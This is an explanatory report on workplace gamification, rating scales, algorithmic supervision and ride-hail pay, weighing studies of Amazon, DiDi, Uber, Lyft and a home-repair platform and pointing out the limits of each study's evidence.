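Amazon ran a small test of software that would make pickers rest when they were going too fast. It did not adopt the limit and has called it "ineffective", according to ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns*. An Amazon witness in a Washington State case explained that the software could not enforce the limit, so the test provides little evidence about whether a working limit would prevent injuries. Amazon says the project simply shows that it regularly examines its safety practices, Common Dreams reports.

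In a trial of job rotation at a Washington warehouse from April to June 2021, pickers spent at least a quarter of their shift on a different job, and muscle and joint injuries fell by 50%. Their average picking rate dropped from 300 items an hour to 260 at first, but by the end it was higher than when the trial began. Three months at one warehouse is limited evidence, but it suggests that repeating one movement all day may be as harmful as doing it quickly, and that injuries can be prevented without losing much output.

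Regulators have struggled to turn this kind of evidence into penalties. Washington State cited Amazon for unsafe conditions in 2021 and 2022, but an administrative body overturned the citations on appeal. The state planned to challenge that decision. In New York, union members at one warehouse have won a state safety investigation, according to the Open Society Foundations' *How Union Members Organized to Hold Amazon Accountable*.

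### Whether the games cause injuries

The evidence about speed does not show that the games injure anyone, and no published study seems to compare injuries with the games on and off. The Senate HELP Committee calls the games and contests harmful, but relies on what workers told its staff. One man said that enticing people to go faster with "little trophies" played a big role in their injuries. A woman who thought the games could break up the monotony also believed they had taken a serious toll on her body.

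These workers know how their bodies feel but, like drivers who get log-off prompts, they can't know what they would have done otherwise. Without the games, they would still have had a rate to meet and a manager checking it.

The games could also cause injuries indirectly, by making people work faster. If they raised productivity by 20%, the average picker in Project Elderwand's data would handle about 480 more items per shift. Based on the team's estimate of the added risk per 100 items, those 480 items would increase the risk of injury by 3% or 4% in total. If injuries instead rose in proportion to the work, they would increase by 20%. If the 20% gain only reflects who chooses to play, the games may not add to injuries at all.

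Amazon is much better placed to find out, since it has the injury records and scan data and can switch the games on and off. In August 2020 the Project Soteria team wrote that it was "exploring the link to injuries" for programs that motivate workers with incentives instead of discipline. The committee asked for more information about that research, and Amazon refused to provide it.

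## Experiments on games, ratings and automated supervision

Outsiders can't experiment with Amazon's warehouse games, but researchers have run comparable tests at other companies and in laboratories. They gave some people a game, a rating scale or an automated supervisor and compared them with people who had something else.

### Games for sales staff and drivers

Mollick and Rothbard (2013), in *Mandatory Fun*, tested a game on the sales staff of a start-up that marketed discounted deals from local businesses. For 18 days, one group played a basketball game built by professional designers, a second group saw only a leaderboard on a big screen, and a third had neither. Closing a deal with someone who came through the company's website counted as a layup, and closing one from a cold call was a jump shot, which earned more points. The winners got champagne but no money. Knowledge at Wharton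 reports that the researchers emailed 448 salespeople, while strategy+business' *Forced Fun Is No Fun at All* gives the number in the study as 242.

The game did not improve sales performance. It made people who "consented" to it feel better about their jobs, but those who did not consent felt worse, and their performance fell slightly.

Mollick and Rothbard, unlike Burawoy, measured consent with a survey. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *People love games but does gamification work*, they asked people whether they had paid close attention to the game, understood how it worked and considered it fair. A person could meet the first two criteria and still resent having to play. The researchers also could not randomly assign consent. Salespeople who already liked the company may have been more willing to follow its game and call it fair, so their good feelings may have come before their consent.

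A follow-up with about 150 students avoided this problem. All of them had to play a game with the same rules, but they could choose a farming theme or one with orcs and wizards. The researchers then gave some of them the theme they had turned down, and these players said they paid less attention. This is better evidence that having a say makes people more willing to play. An operator might therefore also win people over with a choice that changes nothing about the work. Cameron thinks the small decisions in a driver's shift win drivers over in a similar way.

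Two larger experiments at DiDi, China's dominant ride-hail company, did change how much people worked. *Putting Teams into the Gig Economy*, by Ai, Chen and colleagues, describes a 2017 contest in the city of Dongguan. The researchers texted 24,000 active drivers, and 2,343 signed up. They randomly assigned 1,750 of these drivers to teams of seven, while another 350 served as a comparison group and drove for their usual pay. Each team faced a rival team of similar productivity, and each driver tried to complete more trips that day than an opponent on the rival team. Depending on the version of the contest, winning drivers, winning teams or both received prizes worth up to 30 yuan (about $4.50) per driver.

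During the contest, drivers in teams worked longer hours and brought in 12% more revenue than the comparison group. The gain was 19% in teams whose captains had completed a task that required contacting their teammates, and those teams were still ahead two weeks after the contest. But captains and drivers who respond to messages may have been more motivated from the start, so the extra gain does not prove that talking to teammates made people work harder.

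Fewer than one in ten of the invited drivers signed up, so the 12% applies to people who liked the idea of a contest. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the game from that of the cash prizes. About half the drivers won each time, so the prizes cost DiDi an average of 15 yuan per driver per contest. DiDi kept 19% of fares, so a 12% rise would cover that cost only for drivers who were already taking in about 660 yuan a day. At the 11.7 daily trips that a sample of Beijing drivers averaged, they would need an average fare of about 56 yuan. The contest may have cost DiDi more than it earned from the extra driving, at least while it lasted.

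A ranking without prizes is much cheaper than one with them. In *Virtual teams in a gig economy*, Ye, Ai and colleagues organized 27,790 DiDi drivers into teams. Some drivers saw how their team ranked, others saw how they ranked within their team, and a comparison group saw only their own performance. According to the University of Michigan School of Information, the drivers who saw team rankings worked longer hours and brought in significantly more revenue, even though the experiment offered no bonuses. They were still more engaged three months after the experiment ended.

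This is the clearest evidence so far that a game can keep drivers on the road without extra pay. However, the rankings worked only in Beijing and Taiyuan, where drivers had been serving about 90% of requests, and had no significant effect in Kunming, where drivers had already been serving 98%. Longer hours bring in more fares only if passengers are waiting, so a game that helps a few thousand drivers could help them less if every driver played it.

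The DiDi drivers could respond by working longer, which office staff on regular hours mostly cannot do. This may explain why rankings raised output at DiDi when the basketball game did not. Consent may also have mattered in the first DiDi contest, since everyone in it had volunteered. The sales experiment may also have been too small to detect a gain. Ai and colleagues calculated that they needed 340 drivers in each group to reliably detect a 10% change in daily trips. Mollick and Rothbard had at most about 150 people per group if the groups were equal, and could easily have missed a gain of that size. Mollick also suggested that the sales staff were already highly motivated.

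There is less evidence on badges. Jonna Koivisto of the University of Tampere told a Wharton panel that badges increased activity in a two-year e-commerce study, but Knowledge at Wharton does not report the size of the effect. She had identified more than 800 papers on gamification and said very few contained concrete evidence of an effect.

### Five stars or a thumb

Ratings can affect pay as well as access to work. In 2025, Tristan Botelho, Sora Jun, Demetrius Humes and Katherine DeCelles published a study in *Nature* of a platform for home repairs and similar jobs in the United States and Canada. Workers with lower average ratings received a smaller share of what customers paid for later jobs. Customers originally rated workers from one to five stars, but the platform switched without warning to a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

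Rice Business' *Thumbs Up* reports that the researchers had records of 100,759 jobs and nearly 70,000 ratings. Under the old system, white workers averaged 4.79 stars and non-white workers 4.72. That is a difference of one star in every 14 jobs, but because of the pay rule, non-white workers earned only 91 cents for every dollar white workers earned.

The gap in top ratings almost disappeared after the switch. The table combines figures from Rice Business and Rotman Insights Hub's *When star ratings turn sour*.

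*Ratings before and after the platform changed its scale*

| | White workers | Non-white workers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five stars out of five | 86.9% | 83.4% | 3.5 points |
| Thumbs-up | 95.9% | 95.4% | 0.5 points |

Part of this narrowing was inevitable, because almost everyone gets a thumbs-up, which leaves little room for a gap. But the gap also shrank in relative terms. Non-white workers were 27% more likely than white workers to get less than the top rating under the old scale (16.6% against 13.1%), and 12% more likely to get a thumbs-down under the new one (4.6% against 4.1%). Rotman Insights Hub reports that among workers who joined after the change, there was no racial difference in earnings for the same job.

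The researchers think a five-star scale lets customers express a slight bias without noticing it. A customer can take off one star and still feel the rating is good, although four stars is a low score on a platform where most jobs get five. Giving a thumbs-down to someone who did good work is harder to justify.

The platform changed the scale for everyone at once, so there was no comparison group, and other changes around the same time could have contributed. The question may also have changed, because after the switch the platform asked customers only whether they would use the contractor again, which is easier to answer than how good the work was. The new question might explain the smaller gap as much as the thumbs do.

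Follow-up experiments make the scale a more likely explanation. The researchers showed people online made-up workers of different races who performed equally well. Participants who were reluctant to acknowledge racial inequality rated non-white workers lower on the five-star scale, but this happened less when they rated with a thumbs up or down. *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings*, the researchers' own account, reports that keeping the five stars but telling people to consider only whether the work was good or bad also helped. Participants in such studies may guess what the researchers are looking for, and their ratings don't affect a real worker's pay. The field data came only from male workers.

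A platform could instead stop linking pay to such small differences in ratings, which would have narrowed the earnings gap even if customers remained biased. The researchers suggest a similar change, in which customers would give more detailed feedback that does not affect pay. The choice of scale could matter even more for ride-hail drivers, who can lose their accounts if their average rating falls below about 4.6. The Institute for Gender and the Economy's *Changing the five-star rating scale can eliminate effects of racism* suggests that thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings might also reduce discrimination by gender, age or disability, though nobody has yet shown this.

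### People who think software is watching them

Experiments on supervision usually compare how people react to software and to a human boss. In *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, Schlund and Zitek (2024) report four experiments in which people generally reacted differently to the two and liked software less.

In the second, 157 students worked in groups on video calls to think up themes for an amusement park. They were told that either a research assistant or an AI was monitoring them. After three minutes, every group received a message saying it was not producing enough ideas. Each student then had five minutes to invent attractions alone. Those who thought an AI was watching came up with 27% fewer ideas and were much more likely to criticize the monitoring.

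The comparison was not quite fair, because the assistant dropped in and spoke to the students while the "AI Technology Feed" stayed in the call and sent text. In the third experiment, both stayed throughout, without video, and sent the same written message, and the gap narrowed but remained.

*Responses to monitoring by software or a person*

| Participants | Measure | Software | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
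| 107 people recalling their own experiences | Sense of autonomy, from 1 to 7 | 2.81 | 3.32 |
| 157 students on video calls | Ideas produced alone | 6.07 | 8.37 |
| | Criticized the monitoring | 30.9% | 6.6% |
| 117 people in a more closely matched repeat | Ideas produced alone | 6.18 | 7.74 |
| | Criticized the monitoring | 11.7% | 0% |
| 422 people imagining that a call center evaluates them | Sense of autonomy, from 1 to 7 | 2.49 | 2.85 |
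| 392 people imagining that it gives them feedback to help them develop | Sense of autonomy, from 1 to 7 | 3.18 | 3.03 |

Schlund and Zitek expected people to resist because they felt less free. That explanation fits the criticism but not the drop in ideas, since a lower sense of autonomy did not predict producing fewer ideas. The students may have produced fewer because they were distracted or annoyed. Telling a group that is busy writing to produce more also makes an AI look incompetent, and several students complained that it was inaccurate.

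The researchers had created the supposed AI feed in these calls as an ordinary account, with no AI involved, so the experiment measured reactions to the idea of AI monitoring. The two supervisors behaved almost identically, which makes them easier to compare, but people may respond differently to software that can judge their work.

In the last experiment, the disadvantage of software disappeared when participants imagined that it analyzed their calls only to help them improve. However, the participants were not actually doing the job. An operator could easily describe its monitoring as coaching, but workers would probably stop believing this once a colleague was dismissed because of the data.

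### Software that assigns the work

Bai, Dai and colleagues (2022) ran a 15-day experiment with the e-commerce company Alibaba at a warehouse in China, reported in *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity*. They randomly divided 50 workers into two groups in 2019, according to the Olin Blog (2021). One group believed that an algorithm was assigning their lists of items to pick, and the other believed that a person was. The first group thought the process was fairer and worked 15.56% to 17.86% more efficiently, according to McGill Delve's *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms*.

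The researchers attribute the gain to perceived fairness. A picker who gets a long list from a supervisor may suspect favoritism, but has less reason to when software assigns the list. The experiment shows that the "framing of work assignment" matters, as the researchers put it in the UCLA Anderson Review, but not that algorithms assign work better. Each group had only about 25 people, so a few unusually fast pickers could considerably affect the result.

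Peru's environmental enforcement agency tested whether an algorithm assigns work better than managers do. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, studied 95 legal analysts who handled 1,405 cases against companies in the second half of 2023. The algorithm chose cases for 56 analysts, taking into account each case's complexity, expected duration and expiry date. Managers chose cases for the other 39.

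Analysts whose managers assigned their cases finished about 40% of them by the end of the year. Analysts whose cases were assigned by the algorithm finished about 5 percentage points fewer, and their work did not appear to be better, since fines and appeals were similar in both groups. Ferreira and Cermeño León conclude that managers had been giving complex cases to experienced analysts and that the algorithm ended this practice. Managers also knew things that were not in the agency's records, such as who wrote well or stayed reliable under pressure.

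This result is far from certain. The margin of error runs from about 10 points fewer to no difference. Without adjusting for the characteristics of cases and analysts, the estimate is 4.3 points and not statistically significant. The managers also had fewer analysts to consider than usual, so they may have matched cases more carefully than they normally would.

The same trial tested a nudge by adding suggested completion dates, which analysts were free to ignore, to some cases at random. The dates raised timely completion by about 4 points, though this estimate is also uncertain, and they helped mainly when a manager had chosen the cases. The trial measured finished work, whereas Lyft's test of gains and losses measured the hours drivers signed up for. It is hard to call the nudge's influence hidden, because analysts could see the dates and knew what a deadline was for.

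The two trials' results are consistent because the warehouse trial changed who workers thought had assigned their lists, while the Peru trial changed the assignments themselves. The task also matters. Almost any picker can handle a list of items, so a manager's knowledge can improve little, but a difficult legal case needs the right analyst.

The task may also explain why students disliked software while warehouse workers preferred it. People worry about favoritism when they are assigned work, and software seems unlikely to have favorites. When they are evaluated, they worry about being misunderstood, which seems likely with software. Amazon's workers are in both situations, since software sets their pace and records their idle time.

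Tong and colleagues (2021), in *Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback*, used a field experiment to separate the usefulness of AI feedback from people's dislike of it. As they expected, they found strong evidence that AI feedback raised employees' productivity because it was better, and lowered productivity when employees learned it came from AI. A company might therefore be tempted to hide the source. Employees would work better in the short run, but they wouldn't know that an AI was influencing them.

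### Less pay from an AI manager

Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, used working software instead of a pretend AI. They recruited 382 Minecraft players to make an iron pickaxe in three ten-minute rounds. After each round, a manager rated the worker as a beginner (paid 0 cents), intermediate (20 cents) or advanced player (50 cents). The manager was a skilled human player, a human advised by an AI, an AI that judged progress by fixed rules, or an AI that had learned from people's assessments of gameplay videos.

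*Ratings and pay in the Minecraft experiment*

| Who rated the workers | Beginner | Intermediate | Advanced | Average pay per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human manager | 23% | 32% | 46% | 29¢ |
| Human with AI advice | 17% | 52% | 31% | 26¢ |
| AI with fixed rules | 11% | 88% | 1% | 18¢ |
| AI trained on assessments of videos | 47% | 52% | 1% | 11¢ |
| Workers' ratings of themselves | 8% | 61% | 31% | 28¢ if managers had agreed |

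The AI with fixed rules paid about 40% less than the human managers. Its workers still considered their ratings just as fair and showed no clear drop in motivation. They also cared less about whether its ratings matched their own. Dong and colleagues think people take a low rating from a machine less personally, and they warn that this could allow "silent exploitation". The other AI paid about 60% less, and its workers found it less fair and lost some motivation.

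Some of this has a simpler explanation. Most workers thought they were intermediate, and the AI with fixed rules called nearly everyone intermediate. Compared with the human managers, it mainly failed to rate people above their own estimates, and was not clearly more likely to rate them below. Workers also could not talk to one another, so they may have accepted lower pay because they had no easy way to learn that others were earning more for the same task.

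The amounts were also small, with a difference of 33 cents over three rounds between the human managers and the rule-based AI. A driver whose weekly income fell by 40% would notice without comparing pay with anyone.

The finding about motivation is also less firm than the paper's title suggests. The harsher AI lowered motivation by an estimated 0.14 on the study's scale. The milder AI lowered it by an estimated 0.07, with a margin of error from a fall of 0.20 to a rise of 0.05. The milder AI could therefore have lowered motivation as much as the harsher one.

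Neither AI was a language model. *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (2026) had people and 21 language models play a manager who assigns each of a series of projects to an AI system or a human worker. The manager learns how accurate each would be, how much the person would enjoy the project and, in a second experiment, how much is at stake. This can show how much accuracy a model would give up to leave people the work they like, but not how those people would respond to being managed by one.

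How an AI manager is presented also affects people's opinion of it. *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers* (2025) told teams that a human or AI manager would pick their best player, and found that gender bias carried over to the AI. In *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026), participants also judged a manager after it appeared to give an award, though the researchers had chosen the winner at random. Such experiments are useful for studying prejudice, but they show less about how people would treat an AI whose decisions reflected their work.

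### What short trials miss

Most of these experiments ended within three weeks, and some within an hour. A new game may be exciting at first and then become routine. If a game raised output by 10% in its first week and the effect halved every week after that, a three-week trial would find an average gain of almost 6%, but the average over 50 weeks would be only 0.4%. The team rankings at DiDi are reassuring for operators, since drivers were still more engaged three months later.

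Longer hours and faster work can also cause harm that takes months to appear. If the Alibaba workers really did speed up by a sixth, a 15-day trial was far too small to show whether this was safe. Fifty people working for 15 days do about three years of full-time work in total. At the 2023 injury rate in Amazon's US warehouses, one would expect only about 0.2 recordable injuries from that much work, so even a doubling would almost certainly go unnoticed. Similarly, DiDi drivers' revenue does not show how tired they were at the end of a longer day.

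People's opinions of automated managers may improve or worsen over time. Students who disliked the AI feed in a five-minute task might stop noticing it after a month. But warehouse workers who trust an algorithm to be impartial have not yet had it make a serious mistake about them. Cameron's driver who praised the platform's matching changed his mind after a single ban.

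## What trip and pay records show

Ride-hail companies record every login, trip and payment, so their data can cover drivers for much longer than most experiments do. Researchers have obtained some of these records from the companies and others from drivers.

### The value of choosing one's hours

The strongest evidence in the platforms' favor comes from *The Value of Flexible Work* (Chen, Chevalier and colleagues, 2019), which estimates how much Uber drivers gain from deciding when to drive. The figures here are from their 2017 working paper. Uber gave the researchers hourly records from September 2015 to April 2016. Their main analysis covers 197,517 drivers in 20 American cities who had driven in at least 16 of the 36 weeks.

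Regular drivers like these kept short and irregular schedules. In about half of all weeks, they drove 12 hours or less. A driver who worked a particular three-hour block one week, such as Tuesday evening, had only a 47% chance of working the same block the next week.

Chen and colleagues explain these changes with the reservation wage, the lowest pay for which a person would work in a given hour. They could not observe it but could infer its limits from when people drove. If a driver works on Monday afternoon for an expected $15 an hour, the driver's reservation wage at that time is at most $15. If the same driver stays home on Friday night, when the expected pay is $25, the reservation wage at that time is at least $25.

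Each driver made thousands of such decisions, from which the researchers estimated a model with four parts:

reservation wage = usual level for that part of the week + weekly change + daily change + hourly change

The last three are unpredictable. For example, a sick child raises a driver's reservation wage, and an unexpected bill lowers it. For the median driver, the hourly changes had a standard deviation of about $13, which is large compared with typical pay of around $20 an hour.

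A driver's gain from an hour of work is the pay minus the reservation wage. Suppose a driver can earn $20 an hour, and the reservation wage is $10 in half the available hours and $30 in the other half. A driver who can choose when to work takes only the $10 hours and gains $10 from each. A driver who must commit to a schedule before knowing which hours are which gives up time worth $20 an hour on average, so the average gain is zero.

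*Estimated effect of less flexible schedules (medians across drivers)*

| Arrangement | Hours worked per week | Gain per week |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice of every hour | 15.3 | $154 |
| Driver fixes the hours at the start of each day | 7.1 | $49 |
| Driver fixes the hours at the start of each week | 2.5 | $12 |
| Driver chooses each day whether to work an eight-hour taxi shift | 3.1 | $19 |
| Driver commits to the same schedule for a month | 0 | $0 |

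The median driver earned about $330 a week, so a gain of $154 is substantial. The median driver would need 54% more pay to agree to fix their hours each morning.

These estimates probably exaggerate what most people would lose in an ordinary job. In the model, drivers on rigid schedules can't call in sick, and pay stays the same when drivers leave. The drivers had also chosen Uber, so they probably value flexibility more than most workers do. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which applicants for call-center jobs would, on average, give up little pay for flexibility.

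More fundamentally, the model treats every hour a person works as a gain. A driver who is behind on rent may accept $10 an hour to avoid eviction. The model would interpret this as a low reservation wage and therefore a large benefit. It would do the same for a driver who stayed out because of a log-off prompt. It also rules out income targeting by assuming that higher pay always makes an hour more attractive. The study therefore can't show whether operators steer drivers to work hours they would otherwise refuse.

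The model also assumes that drivers know what each hour will usually pay in their city. When Chen and colleagues assumed that drivers knew somewhat less, the median gain fell from $160 to $127 in a sample of 1,000 drivers. Their data come from when Uber calculated fares from time and distance, plus surge pricing, so drivers today may find pay harder to predict.

Uber had some influence over the research, since one of the four authors worked there and another was a former employee with stock options. Under their agreement, the company could check how they presented confidential information but could not dispute the findings. The drivers' irregular schedules are also visible in the raw records, without any model. Fixed shifts would clearly leave many of these drivers worse off, even if $154 a week is too precise an estimate of what they gain by avoiding such shifts.

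### What counts as working time

A driver's hourly pay depends on which hours count as work. If a driver earns £60 in a day with three hours on trips and one on standby, that is £20 an hour without the standby time and £15 an hour with it. If standby rises to two hours, the rate for trip time alone is still £20, but the rate including standby falls to £12.

Uber prefers the first definition, which covers the drive to the pickup and the trip itself. In the London case, the UK Supreme Court upheld an employment tribunal's broader definition, which also includes time when a driver is logged in and available to accept a request. Sharp reports in *The human price of dynamic pay*, written for Britain's Trades Union Congress, that in January 2025 another tribunal took the same view of drivers for the car service Addison Lee.

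The broader definition can overcount working time. Chen and colleagues give the example of someone who leaves the app on during a landscaping job without really expecting a ride. They compromised by counting an hour only if the driver spent at least ten minutes of it on the way to a passenger or carrying one. They included the waiting time within those hours when calculating hourly pay.

For most drivers, though, waiting near likely passengers is part of the job, so the figure that includes waiting time, minus the cost of running the car, is the better guide to whether the work is worth their time.

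### UK drivers' pay after 2023

Uber introduced dynamic pay in London in February 2023 and apparently extended it to the rest of the UK by that summer. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) examined what followed by auditing more than 1.5 million trips that 258 drivers made between 2016 and 2024.

The drivers obtained the records through data subject access requests, which are legal demands under European or UK data protection law for a copy of the data a company holds on a person. Worker Info Exchange, a nonprofit that campaigns for gig workers, made the requests for them. Each reply typically contained 40 to 45 files with little to connect them. The payments had no trip number, so the researchers had to match them to trips by time. They also met 15 drivers to decide what to measure.

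*Average hourly pay in the audit, adjusted for inflation, before the driver's costs*

| Definition of working time | Year before dynamic pay | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Including standby time | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Only driving to pickups and on trips | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

Drivers earned only slightly less for the time they spent on jobs, but they spent less of the day on them. The averages imply that standby time rose from about 4 hours to about 4.7 in a ten-hour day, and that the extra waiting accounts for roughly four-fifths of the fall in hourly pay.

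In most months since 2023, drivers in the audit have spent more time waiting for a job than carrying passengers. Drivers who met with the researchers blamed an influx of new drivers. Their explanation fits the conflict over idle drivers, but the researchers had no records of how many drivers were working in each city.

Among the 114 drivers with records for every month from a year before the change to a year after it, 93 earned less per hour afterward and 21 earned more. The group's average hourly pay fell from £18.52 to £17.07. Average pay among all drivers in the audit held up partly because people who joined later earned more, which suggests that long experience did not protect drivers from the change.

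### Uber's share of the fare

Before dynamic pay, Uber took a fixed share of each fare, at first 20% and later 25%. After dynamic pay began, its share varied from trip to trip. Uber sometimes took more than half of the fare, and on other trips it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid.

Before the audit, a press report found that Uber's share could reach 47%. A spokesman replied that such rates were "not the case when averaged out over the week" and that the take rate had been stable for many years. The audit partly supports this, since the average take rate across trips was still 25%, but the median rose to 29%. If Uber takes 5% of one fare and 29%, 29%, 30% and 32% of four others, the average is 25% even though four of the five rates are higher.

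Uber's average percentage cut across trips also hides differences between cheap and expensive trips. Suppose one passenger pays £10 and another pays £40. At a fixed 25%, Uber gets £12.50 of the £50. If it takes 10% of the small fare and 40% of the large one, the average of the two rates is still 25%, but Uber gets £17, or 34% of the money. Binns and colleagues found in the records that Uber took a larger share of more expensive trips, and that drivers earned less per minute on them.

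This helps explain why Uber's revenue after paying the driver rose 38%, from £8.47 to £11.70 per hour of driving. The comparison is imprecise because Uber's files did not contain usable fares for the year before dynamic pay, and the earlier figure instead covers January 2020 to February 2022. UK prices also rose quickly between the two periods, so some of the increase may be inflation.

Uber also calculates the take rate differently, by subtracting discounts to passengers and fees it passes on to others. On a trip with a full price of £20, a £4 passenger discount and £14 for the driver, the audit counts the other £6 as Uber's share, while Uber would count only the £2 left after the discount. Uber's method is better for judging what the company earns, but the audit's method shows more clearly how much of a trip's full price reaches the driver.

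Drivers can't easily check either figure. Uber removed passengers' fares from drivers' weekly statements and forbids drivers to ask passengers what they paid. Around the start of 2025, it began showing drivers a weekly average take rate, but not the rate for each trip.

### How predictable the pay is

Binns and colleagues also tested whether past experience still helps predict what a trip will pay. They trained statistical models on one year's trips, using more than 60 details such as distance, duration and time of day, and tested them on later years. A perfect model would score 1, one no better than guessing the average every time would score 0, and a worse one would score below 0.

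A model trained on trips from 2021 scored 0.84 on trips from 2022, but one trained on 2022 trips scored −54 on trips from 2023, the year dynamic pay began. The researchers conclude that what drivers had learned over the years may no longer help them. Sharp goes further and says predictability "collapsed".

The full results are more mixed. A model trained on trips from 2017 scored 0.79 on trips from 2023, and one trained on 2019 trips scored 0.83 on 2024 trips. If dynamic pay had made old patterns useless, these models should have failed too. Uber changed some of its data files in February 2022, which may partly explain the score of −54. A model trained on 2023 trips scored 0.89 on 2024 trips, so the new system also has patterns that drivers could learn.

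The test also leaves out much of what drivers mean by unpredictable pay, because it estimates the payment for a trip whose distance and duration are already known. A driver deciding whether to work on a Tuesday morning needs to know how many trips will come and how long the waits will be.

### How far the audit's results apply

The 258 drivers are a tiny fraction of the roughly 100,000 who drive for Uber in the UK, and they all signed up with a group that campaigns against Uber's practices. Drivers whose pay has just fallen have more reason than others to ask for their data, which could make the drop look larger than it was for drivers in general. This would not affect the finding that Uber's share now varies from trip to trip, because that comes directly from the payments.

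The study also had no comparison group of drivers who stayed on the old system. Demand, traffic and the number of drivers could all have changed in 2023, and Binns and colleagues acknowledge they can't isolate the effect of dynamic pay on hourly earnings or waiting. The University of Oxford's *New Oxford research reveals Uber’s algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers worse off* (2025) is less careful and reports that dynamic pricing "has led to" higher fares and lower earnings. The records show that pay fell after the change, but they don't show how much of the fall was caused by it.

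### Lyft's earnings guarantee

In February 2024, Lyft began guaranteeing drivers in some large markets at least 70% of what their passengers paid each week, after taxes and other outside fees. If passengers paid $850 after fees and the driver had received $570, Lyft would add $25 to bring the total to $595. It also began showing drivers how it had divided each fare. Other markets got both changes three months later, which made the effects of the changes easier to study.

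Li and colleagues used records of about 47 million rides to compare drivers in Los Angeles, where the changes came first, with others in and around the city. Lyft supplied the data but did not pay for the research. In all four comparisons, drivers covered by the new policy spent more hours a week on Lyft trips.

*Estimated increase in weekly hours under Lyft's new policy*

| Drivers studied | Compared with | Number of drivers | Increase |
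|---|---|---|---|
| Those working in or near Los Angeles | Similar drivers not yet covered | 55,219 | 33.3% |
| Those working close to the market's border | Drivers just outside it | 9,040 | 19.4% |
| Those with similar activity in both years | The same drivers a year earlier | 5,055 | 21.7% |
| Those who had previously worked only in Los Angeles | The same drivers a year earlier | 1,335 | 8.6% |

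The highest estimate is probably too high. Li and colleagues counted people as covered from the week of their first completed trip in Los Angeles after the launch. Everyone who joined the covered group was therefore driving that week, while some people in the comparison group may not have been driving at all. The border comparison reduces this problem, because drivers on both sides had to complete a trip that week.

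The study's "hours" also include only the time from accepting a ride to dropping off the passenger, because Lyft's data did not show when drivers were logged in and waiting. If a driver is logged in for 20 hours a week and spends 12 of them on rides, shorter waits could raise the ride time to 13 hours. The study would record an increase of about 8% even though the driver was still logged in for 20 hours.

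The reported increase in hourly earnings of 18% to 81% is even harder to interpret, because the averages appear to count weeks without driving as zero. Someone who earned the same per hour but drove in more weeks would then seem to have had a raise.

Lyft introduced the guarantee and the fare details together, so their effects are hard to separate. Li and colleagues looked separately at drivers whose share had been above 70% in every week before the change. The guarantee would have added nothing to these drivers' past pay, but their hours rose by 31%, compared with 42% for everyone else. The researchers take this as a sign that showing drivers the fare details had an effect of its own, but these drivers may also have liked knowing that their share could not fall below 70% in future. Both estimates use the broadest comparison, so they may be too high for the same reason as the 33.3% estimate.

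Some of the extra driving for Lyft may have replaced driving for Uber. In preliminary results, drivers who also worked for other platforms responded more strongly, which could mean they moved hours to Lyft without working more in total. The revenue Lyft kept per hour from these drivers also rose, so it did not lose by the change.

Li and colleagues suggest that such guarantees could replace minimum pay laws, but a driver with a guaranteed share of fares can still earn very little per hour. Under Lyft's policy, a driver who waits three hours for one $20 fare is entitled to $14, or less than $5 an hour. The policy only limits the share of a driver's total fares that Lyft can keep over a week.

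### Pay that depends on the person

In a fixed-rate system, two drivers who do the same trip get the same pay. Dubal argues that companies are abandoning this principle. She says they collect data on people as they work and use it to pay them different amounts for much the same job, under changing rules that workers can't see. She calls this algorithmic wage discrimination. A platform could offer each driver the least that person would accept, just as an airline might try to charge each traveler the most they would pay.

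Dubal objects to more than low pay. If a company can adjust every payment, working harder or gaining experience may not raise people's earnings, and they can't plan around their income. In a passage that Binns and colleagues quote, she warns that such systems undermine "the possibility of economic stability and mobility through work".

Pay that varies by trip is different from pay that varies by person. If one driver gets an offer of £14 for an airport trip and another gets £11 ten minutes later, demand may have fallen in between, which would make the pay dynamic but not personal. Dubal's fear would be justified if both drivers were in the same place at the same time and the second got £11 because of a record of accepting low offers.

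Uber's own statements give some reason to suspect this. When its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, told investors about matching trips to drivers' "behavioral patterns", he also described estimates for every trip "based on the driver" and a focus on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver". This comes closer to describing personal pay than the remark about matching does, but he was describing the company's direction, not a formula. Binns and colleagues also list the probability that a driver will cancel among the factors in dynamic pay. Uber could estimate that from the individual's history or from what drivers usually do on similar trips.

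Drivers' experiences are consistent with pay being set individually for each driver, but can't prove it. Mehmet, a London driver whom Sharp interviewed, said he now gets offers of £6 or £7 for journeys that could once have paid £15. He said his income stayed about the same whether he worked more or fewer hours, and he suspected that the algorithm capped it. But his extra hours may have been ones with little demand, which would also keep his income flat.

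The audit does not settle the question either. The 93 drivers who lost and the 21 who gained had earned similar amounts before dynamic pay and did not clearly differ in hours or experience. Those who gained tended to accept somewhat more of the trips they were offered. Uber might have rewarded them for this, or they might have worked in busier areas where most offers were worth taking. Sharp writes of "what appears to be personalised algorithmic decisions", but Binns and colleagues did not test for them.

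Platforms can also profit from varying pay without knowing anything about individuals. In *Driver Surge Maps for Supply Rebalancing with Downstream Matching* (2026), Xu, Mo and colleagues, one of whom works at Lyft, designed a method for setting bonuses by area. Every matched driver in an area gets the same bonus, but two drivers a few streets apart could get quite different pay. In simulations based on New York City, the method raised the platform's profit by 2% to 8% compared with the best alternative.

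The same work also shows why a company might want to personalize pay. For the platform, a bonus is wasted on drivers who would have taken the trip anyway. If a $5 bonus goes to ten drivers and only two of them needed it, the platform spends $50 to gain two drivers. If it could identify those two, it would spend $10. This motive is not evidence that platforms do personalize pay.

Workers have built tools to compare their pay. Researchers and nonprofit workers' groups developed the Shipt Calculator, which lets workers on the gig platform Shipt track and share their earnings. It showed that a new pay algorithm had affected different workers differently. FairFare combines the records of American ride-hail drivers to estimate the share of fares that Uber keeps. Binns and colleagues report that FairFare influenced a Colorado law on the information drivers must see before they accept a ride.

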